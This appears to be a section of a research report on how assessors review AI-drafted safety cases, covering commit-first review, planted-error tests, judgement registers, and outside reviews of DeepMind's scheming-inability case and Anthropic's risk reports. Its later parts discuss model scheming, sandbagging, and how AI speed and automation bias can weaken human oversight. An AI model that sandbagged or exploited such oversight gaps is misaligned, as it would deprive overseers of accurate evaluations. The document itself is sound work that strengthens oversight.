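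Biro and colleagues' study of physicians remains the nearest test of whether experts catch known flaws in AI prose. Physicians could recognise the flaws it tested from their medical training, and none was an unexplained threshold or an unsupported claim that the evidence was sufficient. Repeating the study with safety assessors and full-length arguments would fill part of this gap. But a high miss rate could be attributed to fluent writing only if some assessors reviewed equally polished human drafts and others reviewed plainer versions of the same argument.

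## Review practices that secure an independent judgement

Nobody knows how much trust in machines, fluent prose and having a draft to correct each contribute to poor review of AI drafts. Whatever the mix, none of these can influence a threshold that an assessor chose before the draft arrived. Other practices give assessors a reason to look harder, such as holding a named person responsible for the result or testing whether reviewers catch planted errors. Experiments support some of these practices, but most of them used short tasks with right answers.

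### Deciding before opening the draft

In commit-first review, the assessor records a judgement before seeing the machine's. Stein recommends this for important AI-generated findings in nuclear review. For a safety case, it could work like this:

1. The developer sends the assessor a description of the system and the evidence, but not the argument.
2. The assessor writes down which hazards the argument should cover, what threshold the system should meet and what evidence would be enough, with reasons, and files the dated note.
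3. The assessor opens the draft and lists every difference from the note.
4. For each difference, the assessor adopts the draft's choice for a stated reason, keeps their own for a stated reason, or asks the developer to justify the draft.

For the invented draft about model M, the result might be:

| Judgement | Assessor's note | AI draft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Repeated attempts, and attempts with a person's help | One unaided attempt per task | The developer must test the other conditions or explain why they don't matter |
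| Threshold | 10%, because a single success could do serious damage | 50% | The developer must show where 50% comes from |
| Sufficiency | About 200 tasks | 60 tasks | The assessor accepts 60, because they cover every type of damaging task in the note |

The assessor's 10% may be no better than the draft's 50%. But the two figures now disagree, and somebody has to explain why.

However, the evidence can reveal the draft's framing. An assessor who sees a log with one attempt per task may infer that one attempt is the normal test, and an assessor who has seen M score 20% may choose a threshold with that score in mind. It would be safer to send the system description first and withhold the results until the assessor has filed the note. Even then, an assessor who read the developer's previous report may have adopted its framing.

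### What happens when people decide first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea online with 199 American adults. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others faced a "cognitive forcing function", a step meant to make them think. They had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

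| Choice of ingredient to remove | Advice shown at once | Forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

With the forcing steps, participants followed wrong advice less, by 0.36 standard deviations, and gave more correct answers on questions where the advice was wrong, by 0.66. Wrong advice had lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the forcing steps restored 19 of them.

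Yet overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the averages imply that when it was right, people who faced a forcing step were correct about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. They seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad. If these effects stayed the same for a better AI, forcing steps would cause more errors than they prevented once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. They could still be worthwhile for a safety assessor, because wrongly questioning a sound threshold means the developer has to explain it, while accepting a bad one may put a dangerous system into use.

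Participants rated the forcing designs more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it, but those differences may be due to chance. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

Professionals reacted in much the same way. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's output along with the X-ray, while others recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing it and could then revise their diagnosis. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. They took no longer, but when the AI disagreed with them, they rarely revised their diagnosis and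 were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

Committing to a judgement first can make people stubborn. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In the fourth step above, assessors therefore give a reason whether they keep their own choice or give it up. The order may also matter little for average accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

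Some people abandon their first answer too easily. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions unaided and then again with a language model's help. When their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own only 64.6% of the time. They kept it 35% of the time when the model's wrong answer came with a supporting citation, and 92% of the time when it didn't.

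People seem much more likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are unsure of their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports how 27 people solving puzzles responded when their first answer differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident. Few assessors will feel sure of a 10% threshold, so many may drop it on seeing 50% in the AI's draft.

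Even then, the note leaves a record of the change. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes one measure of deference, the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate. An assessor who writes 10%, reads 50% and settles on 30% has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. Without the note, a demand for 30% would look like independent criticism of the draft. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in computational pathology, found a moderate pull towards the AI's estimates and a stronger one under time pressure, so assessors also need enough time to reconcile the note with the draft.

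It is uncertain how well these practices work on a long argument. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most remedies for overreliance target decisions with correct and incorrect choices. An assessor who gives an estimate of 10% can defend it only with reasons, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

### Making someone answer for the result

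An assessor can also write a careless note. Accountability is meant to prevent this, but its effect seems to depend on whether people feel responsible. Stein cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which feeling personally accountable reduced omission and commission errors, while merely complying with a procedure did not give the same protection.

An earlier study of airline-style cockpits suggests that it is hard to make people feel accountable. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and found no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more, whatever they had been told. But the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

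Sharing responsibility between reviewers does not ensure that each of them feels responsible. In Skitka's simulator experiment, pairs did no better than individuals, even though the experimenters had told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring the gauges. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so they could not give the gauges their full attention. Many second signatories on a safety case probably also have other work that divides their attention.

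Assessors could divide the responsibility instead of sharing it. One could answer for the framing, another for the thresholds and a third for the sufficiency judgements. Nobody appears to have tested this on safety cases, and it would work badly if each assessor ignored the other two parts.

Stein wants the person who approves an AI-generated finding to be responsible for its correctness, and wants the sign-off to record who exercised independent judgement and on what basis. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without such a basis. For frontier AI, it may take years to learn whether a finding was correct, if anyone ever does. In the meantime, an organisation can hold assessors responsible for what it can check, such as whether they filed their notes before opening the draft and whether their reasons for changing a threshold make sense.

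The organisation also has to make it safe for assessors to disagree with the draft. An assessor who expects trouble for delaying a launch has a strong reason to agree with it, however clearly the procedure assigns responsibility. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, and conclude that training, doctrine and procedures biased Patriot's operators towards the system and AEGIS's operators towards human judgement. Their AEGIS case also includes harm from a bias against the automation. Rewarding assessors for the number of objections they raise could create a similar bias against the draft.

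### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Stein recommends periodic blind tests in which somebody deliberately inserts errors and records how many the reviewers find, because a dated note or a named signatory does not show whether reviewers would catch a bad judgement. A falling detection rate could reveal growing automation bias even if the AI's performance has not declined.

In a safety case for M, a test coordinator might replace a justified 5% threshold with an unexplained 50%, delete the section on users who help the model, or add a claim that 60 tasks are enough. The coordinator would keep a sealed list of the changes and restore the original text before anyone made a decision about M.

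Airports have used a similar method for years. Threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices them. The officer gets immediate feedback, then examines the bag again without the inserted image. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who spotted more of the projected items also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure a skill that matters outside the test.

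Detecting a decline in reviewers' performance takes many planted errors. Suppose reviewers find 80% of planted errors in their first year with AI drafts, and the rate then falls to 60%. With ten planted errors a year, they might find eight and then six. But reviewers whose performance had not changed would find six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence of a decline. The organisation needs about 82 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. Detecting a fall to 70% would require about 294 per period, and detecting a fall to 40% would require 23.

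A developer that publishes two or three risk reports a year cannot plant 82 errors in them without making them unreadable. It could instead plant five errors in a report and have six assessors review it separately, which would give 30 results. Three such reports would give 90. Those results would be less informative than 90 independent ones, because all six assessors may miss an especially obscure error. Practice reviews of old safety cases could provide more results.

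Comparing individuals is even harder. Buser and colleagues estimate that an officer needs to see an average of 125 projected images before 70% of the variation between officers' scores reflects real differences in performance, and 481 before 90% does. The average officer saw 345 in six months. No safety assessor will review nearly that many planted errors, so they are better suited to judging a review process than to ranking the people in it.

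The airport results also suggest some problems to avoid in these tests. Average scores rose over the four years until many officers were close to the maximum and the tests no longer distinguished well between them. The officers may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the pictures. Officers who see threats only through projection may also assume that a bag is safe once the system confirms that it contains no projected item. Safety assessors could relax in the same way after finding as many planted errors as they expected, so the coordinator should not disclose how many there are. The airport data contained no usable count of false alarms, so a test of safety assessors should also count objections to sound passages. Otherwise, an assessor could find every planted error by objecting to every sentence.

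A more basic limit is that the coordinator can only delete a hazard they know about, so the tests cannot measure whether assessors would notice a hazard that nobody has thought of. These tests resemble the planted-error tests of personal understanding described earlier, but they are meant to monitor reviewers over time, not to qualify one person to make one decision.

### Reviewing without AI

Reviewers who always work with AI may lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft needed a manual recovery, but the crew's control inputs were not suited to one. Stein uses the crash to show how fragile skills can become when automation normally does the work, but cautions against blaming the crash on automation bias alone.

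Stein proposes carrying out selected reviews without AI on a fixed schedule. The organisation also has to keep the underlying data, older analysis tools and manual procedures available so that reviewers can work without the AI.

If a developer used AI to write the safety case, an assessor who works without AI tools is still reading AI-drafted text. A review without AI would have to start from the system description and evidence, or use a section that people wrote. A second team could do this for one part of the case while the usual team reviews the AI draft. This would give people practice in reviewing without AI. If the second team kept finding hazards that the usual team had missed, the organisation would also learn of a weakness in its ordinary reviews.

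The evidence for such exercises is indirect. Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias more when pilots experience deliberate automation failures than when instructors only warn them. This finding supports practising with faulty AI drafts at least as much as practising without them.

### Support for Stein's five controls

Commit-first review, accountability and AI-free exercises all belong to a set of five controls that Stein proposes for nuclear review. Their support varies:

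| Control | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | A qualified reviewer assesses safety-significant findings before seeing the AI's output | Experimental: people accept less wrong advice, but also less right advice |
| Uncertainty and limits | The AI's output gives its assumptions, confidence and closeness to thresholds a prominent place | Experimental but mixed |
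| Traceability | Every AI-generated finding links to its source or requirement | Experimental but mixed |
| Periodic manual review | Staff carry out selected reviews without AI | Inferred from the loss of unused skills and from pilot training |
| Accountability and monitoring | Named people answer for judgements, and the organisation tracks acceptance, disagreement and planted-error detection | Mixed experiments on accountability; monitoring inferred, with a precedent in baggage screening |

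Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. But in the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure brought no significant improvement over the version without that display. Links to the case file seem to have helped law students check debt claims, while citations made physicians more willing to accept wrong answers. A link probably helps only if the reviewer opens it and checks whether the source supports the claim.

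Stein draws these controls from research in several industries and does not report a trial of the full set. Some controls may also weaken one another. For example, an assessor with a fully traceable draft may see less need to write an independent note.

### Keeping the cost below the saving

One objection is that independent review uses up the time that AI drafting saved. Suppose a safety case contains 80 claims and an assessor needs five hours to form and record an independent judgement on each, for a total of 400 hours. If the AI draft saved 200 hours of writing, the developer and the assessor together have lost 200 hours.

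Stein proposes reserving independent verification for safety-significant findings, where an undetected error would do enough harm to justify the time it takes. If ten of the 80 claims qualify, verification time falls to 50 hours, leaving 150 of the saved hours.

But anyone who chooses the ten claims from the draft cannot include a hazard that the draft leaves out. The assessor should therefore list the hazards for the whole system before opening the draft, which might take another day or two, and work out detailed thresholds and evidence only for the claims that matter most.

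In the veterinary study by Fogliato and colleagues, the AI's early advice had very little influence on findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal, so making radiologists decide first would have helped least with the most serious findings. But radiologists are trained to recognise those conditions, whereas no assessor has comparable training in judging how often a model like M can be allowed to succeed at a damaging task. Independent review is probably most valuable for claims that are both important and hard to check. For M, those are the claims about the 50% threshold and the adequacy of the 60 tasks, rather than the test score.

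AI drafting saves the developer time, but commit-first review takes up the assessor's time, and an outside reviewer of an Anthropic risk report has only 30 days. Developers could ease this by sending the system description while they are still preparing the draft, so that the assessor could file the note before the 30 days began.

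## Review practices that expose and contest embedded judgements

An assessor who has filed a careful note still needs someone to ask about "the 50% level of concern" and a way to test it against criticism. Developers can help by recording who made each choice and why. Assessors can look for reasons the argument might fail, or build an argument for the opposite conclusion. Outside reviewers have used these methods to challenge real safety documents from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and researchers have begun to test whether AI can do some of the criticism.

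### Recording who chose what

A judgement register lists the choices on which an argument depends. Each framing, threshold and sufficiency judgement gets an author, a reason and the alternatives the author rejected. If the developer of model M filled one in honestly, it might contain these entries:

| Judgement | Author | Reason | Rejected alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unaided attempt per task | Head of testing | Sixty runs used up the computing budget | Five attempts; attempts with a person's help |
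| 50% level of concern | Nobody; the drafting model supplied it | None | None |
| 60 tasks are enough | Head of testing | They cover every type of task in last year's report | 200 tasks, at more than three times the cost |

The review should stop at the second row until somebody takes responsibility for a figure. The reasons in the other rows are weak. A limited budget explains why testers ran each task once, but it does not justify assuming that users will try only once. Last year's report may have left out the same types of task.

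The rejected alternatives are a useful check, because someone who really chose 50% will usually have considered another figure and can explain what was wrong with it. But a language model can fill in every column in seconds, including alternatives nobody considered, so an entry is worth little unless its author can defend it in conversation. Engineers should also write the entries when they make the choices. If they reconstruct their reasons months later, they might misremember them, like the pilots who "remembered" cues that had not been there.

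A register probably works better for thresholds and sufficiency judgements than for framing, because it contains only the choices that somebody noticed. An assessor can search a draft for numbers and words such as "enough" and check that each has an entry, but a class of users that nobody thought about won't appear in the draft.

Nobody appears to have tested a full register on a safety case, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has some of the elements of one. "Threat modeling is sufficient" is a numbered claim with its own section, so a reviewer can dispute it directly. The report also has a section on considerations outside the scope of its misalignment assessment, and its introduction lists thresholds that have changed since the previous report.

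### Searching for defeaters in the draft about model M

A register shows where a judgement came from. An assessor can test whether the judgement is sound by searching the argument for defeaters. Yu and colleagues describe two kinds: rebutting defeaters, which are supported arguments against a claim, and undercutting defeaters, which add facts that weaken the case for it.

The draft about M contains evidence against its own claim. The first sentence says that M cannot complete damaging long tasks on its own, but the second says that M completed 12 in testing. Unless the test tasks are easier than the real ones, "cannot" is false. The developer presumably means that M succeeds too rarely to matter, but that is a different claim, and it depends entirely on the threshold.

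The assessor should also record defeaters that fail. One example is the objection that 60 tasks are too few to measure a success rate. If the tasks are a random sample of those that matter, 12 successes in 60 give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%. The whole range is well below 50%, so bad luck in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the low score. A biased choice could still explain it, because the interval covers only random variation.

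The number of attempts is a more serious problem. Suppose every task has an independent 20% chance of success each time M tries it. The chance of failing five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so M would complete 67% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. It would cross the 50% threshold on the fourth attempt, at 59%. If M instead always completes the same 12 tasks and always fails the other 48, its rate stays at 20% however often it tries.

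The truth could easily lie in between. If M always completes six tasks and has a one-in-nine chance on each of the other 54, it will complete 12 on average on the first attempt. After five attempts at each task, the expected completion rate is 50%, which is the level of concern.

The test log cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it records only one attempt per task. The draft's framing hides the question of which one holds, and an assessor who only rechecks the 20% figure will not uncover it. The developer can get a first answer by rerunning the 12 tasks that M completed. If M always completes the same tasks, all 12 will succeed again. If success is independent, only two or three will, and in the mixed case about seven will. Measuring the five-attempt rate directly would take up to four more attempts at each of the 48 failed tasks, or at most 192 runs.

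The developer might reply that a failed attempt at something damaging could set off an alarm, in which case neither M nor its user would get five tries. That may be true, but the argument would then depend on how well people monitor M, rather than on what M can do, and the draft contains no evidence about monitoring. The developer might also say that whoever chose 50% had already allowed for repeated attempts, which reviewers could check in the register.

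### Arguing for the opposite conclusion

A list of defeaters can leave an assessor with ten doubts and no idea whether they matter together. A counter-case is an argument, built with the same care as the safety case, that the system is not safe enough. For M, it might run as follows:

1. M can complete some damaging long tasks, since it completed 12 of the 60 in the test.
2. Real users can try again after a failure, and can help M when it gets stuck.
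3. Under those conditions, M would succeed much more often than 20% of the time.
4. One success could do serious damage, so even 20% would be too high.

This argument and the draft use the same 12 successes but differ on whether users can retry, whether retrying helps and how much damage one success does. The developer can investigate all of these differences. The third claim depends on the rerun and would be weaker if M always failed the same 48 tasks, though help from a user might still raise M's success rate.

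Leveson's complaint about safety cases is that people can always construct an argument that a system is safe. A determined critic can also always construct an argument against its safety, so the existence of a counter-case does not prove the system unsafe. An assessor has to compare the evidence for each claim on which the two arguments disagree. Counter-cases also take time to write, so it makes sense to write them only against the parts of a safety case on which the decision depends.

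### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how outsiders applied these practices to a real argument in April 2026. DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Nothing suggests that a language model drafted the argument, so the review is evidence about contesting embedded judgements in general, not about AI drafts.

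Six people with experience in safety engineering, governance and machine learning each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. For some, it was their first work on safety cases. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft of the reviewers' paper, but otherwise had little contact with them. The reviewers used a method that Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, had helped to develop, so this was not an independent test of the method.

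Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then examined the case's scope and built its own model of the system and how it could cause harm. Two members each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters, then criticised the other's work. Others searched for counterexamples and checked whether the cited sources supported the claims. Finally, the team brainstormed counter-cases and developed the three most promising.

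The reviewers found every kind of embedded judgement discussed in this report. The case was framed as covering "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether that meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. They also could not tell whether the "model" included the tools and memory it might have in use, or whether the case covered a person misusing a scheming model.

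The missing threshold was for "severe harm". In other work, DeepMind had declined to set an exact one because it thought society should decide. The reviewers objected that nobody can review a safety claim without knowing what it rules out. They drew on definitions in American legislation and British security guidance to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. A register entry from DeepMind would have saved them this work, or at least given them something to dispute.

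Their most interesting challenge was to the logic. DeepMind's argument had two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both claims are true, but the reviewers challenged the first with counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, one change with privileged access got past ordinary controls without exceptional stealth.

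Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike qualifies. DeepMind could also reply that both events were accidents, whereas its claim was about deliberate misbehaviour. But it supported that claim partly by arguing that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and one good counterexample is enough to refute this.

The reviewers assessed the second branch by asking whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported narrow claims about the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use. They considered the probabilities too subjective to publish, and wrote that the exercise was more useful for making them think than for its results.

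The same question helps with model M, which might have a 20% chance of completing each task or might always complete the same fifth of the task pool. If the 60 tasks are a random sample from a large pool, the chance of scoring exactly 12 is about 13% in both cases. The score therefore gives no reason to prefer either explanation, however carefully the testers recorded it.

The three counter-cases gathered the objections into arguments against deployment:

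- **The tests cannot carry the claim.** They were narrow and overlapped with one another, and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly.
- **Human oversight may be weaker than assumed.** An AI can act faster and produce more than people can check, and its overseers are themselves prone to automation bias and fatigue.
- **Testing the product is not enough.** Other safety-critical industries also require evidence about how an organisation develops and runs a system.

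The review does not establish how well the method works. The reviewers judged the case by the standard of a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as research. Some of the missing analyses may exist inside the company. There was only one round of criticism, and the reviewers thought that with closer contact they might have sent the case back early and asked for more information. There was no agreed list of the case's real flaws, so the share the team found is unknown.

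It is also unclear how much the structure added. The reviewers noted that many of their concerns had surfaced at the first reading, and that members with more relevant experience had spotted more of them. The structured work turned these doubts into specific arguments but missed some. When the team returned to its first notes at the end, it found that it had never followed up the objection that a model might be partly able to scheme. The notes kept that objection from being lost, much like the notes in commit-first review.

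### METR's disputes with Anthropic

DeepMind's reviewers worked mostly from published material. METR has had much more access to Anthropic, and its reviews show how much a conclusion can differ from the judgements underlying it. Here too, nothing indicates that a language model drafted the reports.

METR objected to the February 2026 report's use of a staff survey as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also challenged the argument's framing, which overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it. A review that gave only the verdict would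 have hidden both these objections and METR's reliance on later evidence.

METR published two reviews of the February report, one of the original text and one that allowed for the corrections it expected. It recommends the first to readers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the claims did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Keeping both versions lets readers see which judgements changed after objections.

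The argument about the August report concerned a threshold in Anthropic's policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, for the threshold to be met, the company must observe or expect that its models are improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in METR's assessment.

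*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company hedged more in the private version. Its best estimate was slightly under two, and it thought an overestimate was more likely than an underestimate, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

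METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An assessor who asked only whether the models were safe enough would have missed this disagreement.

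The public sentence is hard to defend as a summary of the evidence. Although 1.97 is less than 2, nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell them apart. In METR's later analysis, which Brinsa summarises, a benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that sets a threshold of 2 should therefore decide in advance whether its best estimate has to exceed the threshold or whether a substantial chance of exceeding it is enough. That decision is also an embedded judgement and belongs in the register.

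Five days after METR's review, Anthropic changed its answer, stating in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The change may have had nothing to do with the review, but it shows how much can depend on the words "or expect" in a threshold.

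This challenge required access to more than the public report. From that report alone, an assessor could have asked how Anthropic knew that the speed-up was below two, but could not have known that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Not every METR review has had the same access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing.

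Reviews that rely on confidential evidence are also harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, but not what had been redacted. Outsiders can see that a qualified reviewer disputes the company's judgement, but they have to take much of the reviewer's own judgement on trust.

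### Can AI critics do some of this work?

A single round of the DeepMind review took four person-months, and METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August to October. An AI critic is much faster. Claude Mythos 5 reviewed Anthropic's August report in 24 minutes, and one of its criticisms was about sufficiency.

Researchers have tried AI critics on assurance cases for several years. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues had a language model look for defeaters in two existing cases. It found some that people had already identified and some plausible new ones. This early demonstration used a model that is now long out of date. It showed that a model can produce reasonable objections, but did not establish that it finds the important ones.

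In November 2025, Yu and colleagues had four models carry out whole reviews of assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and used those rules to write the models' instructions. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models detected and described some real problems, but they also invented others and made comments too general to help anyone fix the case. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

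Their three numerical scores measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. A review can score well on all three and still miss the one threshold that matters. Newer models would probably write better reviews, but to learn whether they catch bad judgements, researchers would have to plant some and count how many the reviews identify. This test is easier to run on AI critics than on people. A safety team may struggle to collect 82 results from its human reviewers in a year, whereas an AI critic can review hundreds of altered drafts in a day. The main difficulty is inventing enough different flaws to plant.

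AI models may be particularly weak at recognising which ideas matter. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Choosing between research proposals is different from criticising a safety case, but both require judging which considerations are important. On this evidence, that judgement has not improved as models have become more capable.

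### Critics that believe reassurance

An AI critic can also defer to the document it is supposed to criticise. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in October with models that looked for security flaws in computer code. Each audit concerned either the vulnerable or the repaired version of one function (a short unit of a program). The models received notes from an automatic analysis tool that were either true or wrong about whether a safety check was present, with errors in both directions. The study covered 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

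True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models had the code and could have examined the assurances in the same way, but they disputed them far less often than the false alarms.

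This pattern is worrying for safety cases, which consist largely of assurances. Such a critic might accept "The 60 tasks cover enough to support this conclusion" without checking it. A safety case is also harder to check than a short function, because no line of code can show whether 60 tasks are enough. However, Liu and Gao's notes came from a tool whose output the models may have had reason to accept. A critic told that the draft comes from a developer with a stake in the outcome might check it more carefully.

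Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The best instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, looked promising at first but failed on new data. A separate checking step worked better. The model compared each note with the code on its own, and was then given the refuted notes for the full audit. For one model, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs. For a second, the gain was about half as large and could be due to chance.

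For the draft about M, this suggests giving an AI critic one claim at a time, with the evidence for it, before it reads the whole argument. The critic would then have to look for support for the 50% figure and would find none. But checking claims one by one cannot reveal a missing claim, and may make a critic more likely to accept a flawed argument. In a preliminary experiment on 30 pairs, Liu and Gao's model judged 10 correctly without notes, but only five or six when it had to work through the tool's findings as a checklist. After completing the checklist, it was more likely to call the code safe.

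### Shared blind spots and trivial objections

A model that reviews its own draft may overlook the same things it missed when writing it. Suppose a draft omits 20 of a system's 100 hazards, and a critic normally finds 80% of the hazards missing from a draft. If the critic's blind spots are unrelated to the drafter's, it should find 16 of the 20. But if neither the critic nor the drafter can recognise 12 of them, the critic can find at most eight. The developer could still truthfully report that an AI reviewed the draft and found several new hazards, and readers might take this as a sign that few remain.

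Using a model from another company should reduce the overlap, but models are trained on much of the same text and may share assumptions about what a safety case should contain. Changing what the critic reads may help more. One critic could receive only the description of M and its users, and build a counter-case without seeing the draft. If the counter-case includes repeated attempts, the assessor can see that the draft omits them. People still need to search for hazards themselves, because they may know things about the system that aren't in the critics' documents.

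An AI critic can also raise more objections than an assessor has time to investigate. Suppose it raises 100 objections to a draft, five of them serious, and each takes half an hour to investigate. An assessor who has ten hours and picks 20 at random will find one of the serious five on average. If the same assessor would have found two in ten hours of unaided reading, the critic has made the review worse. Asking the critic to rank its objections would solve this only if it could identify the serious ones, and the *TASTE* results give little reason to rely on that.

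Human reviewers can overload a developer too. The DeepMind review mixes complaints about notation with the CrowdStrike counterexample, and a reader has to work out which could change a decision. A partial remedy is to require reviewers, human or machine, to name the claim each objection disputes and state what should happen if the objection is right. For example, an objection that the draft does not define "long task" might lead to a clearer sentence, while an objection that M may pass 50% after four attempts should lead to new tests and perhaps a delay.

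An assessor should also be wary of measuring progress by the number of objections resolved. A developer that receives 100 objections could answer the 95 trivial ones, truthfully report that it had resolved 95%, and still have no answer to any of the five that matter.
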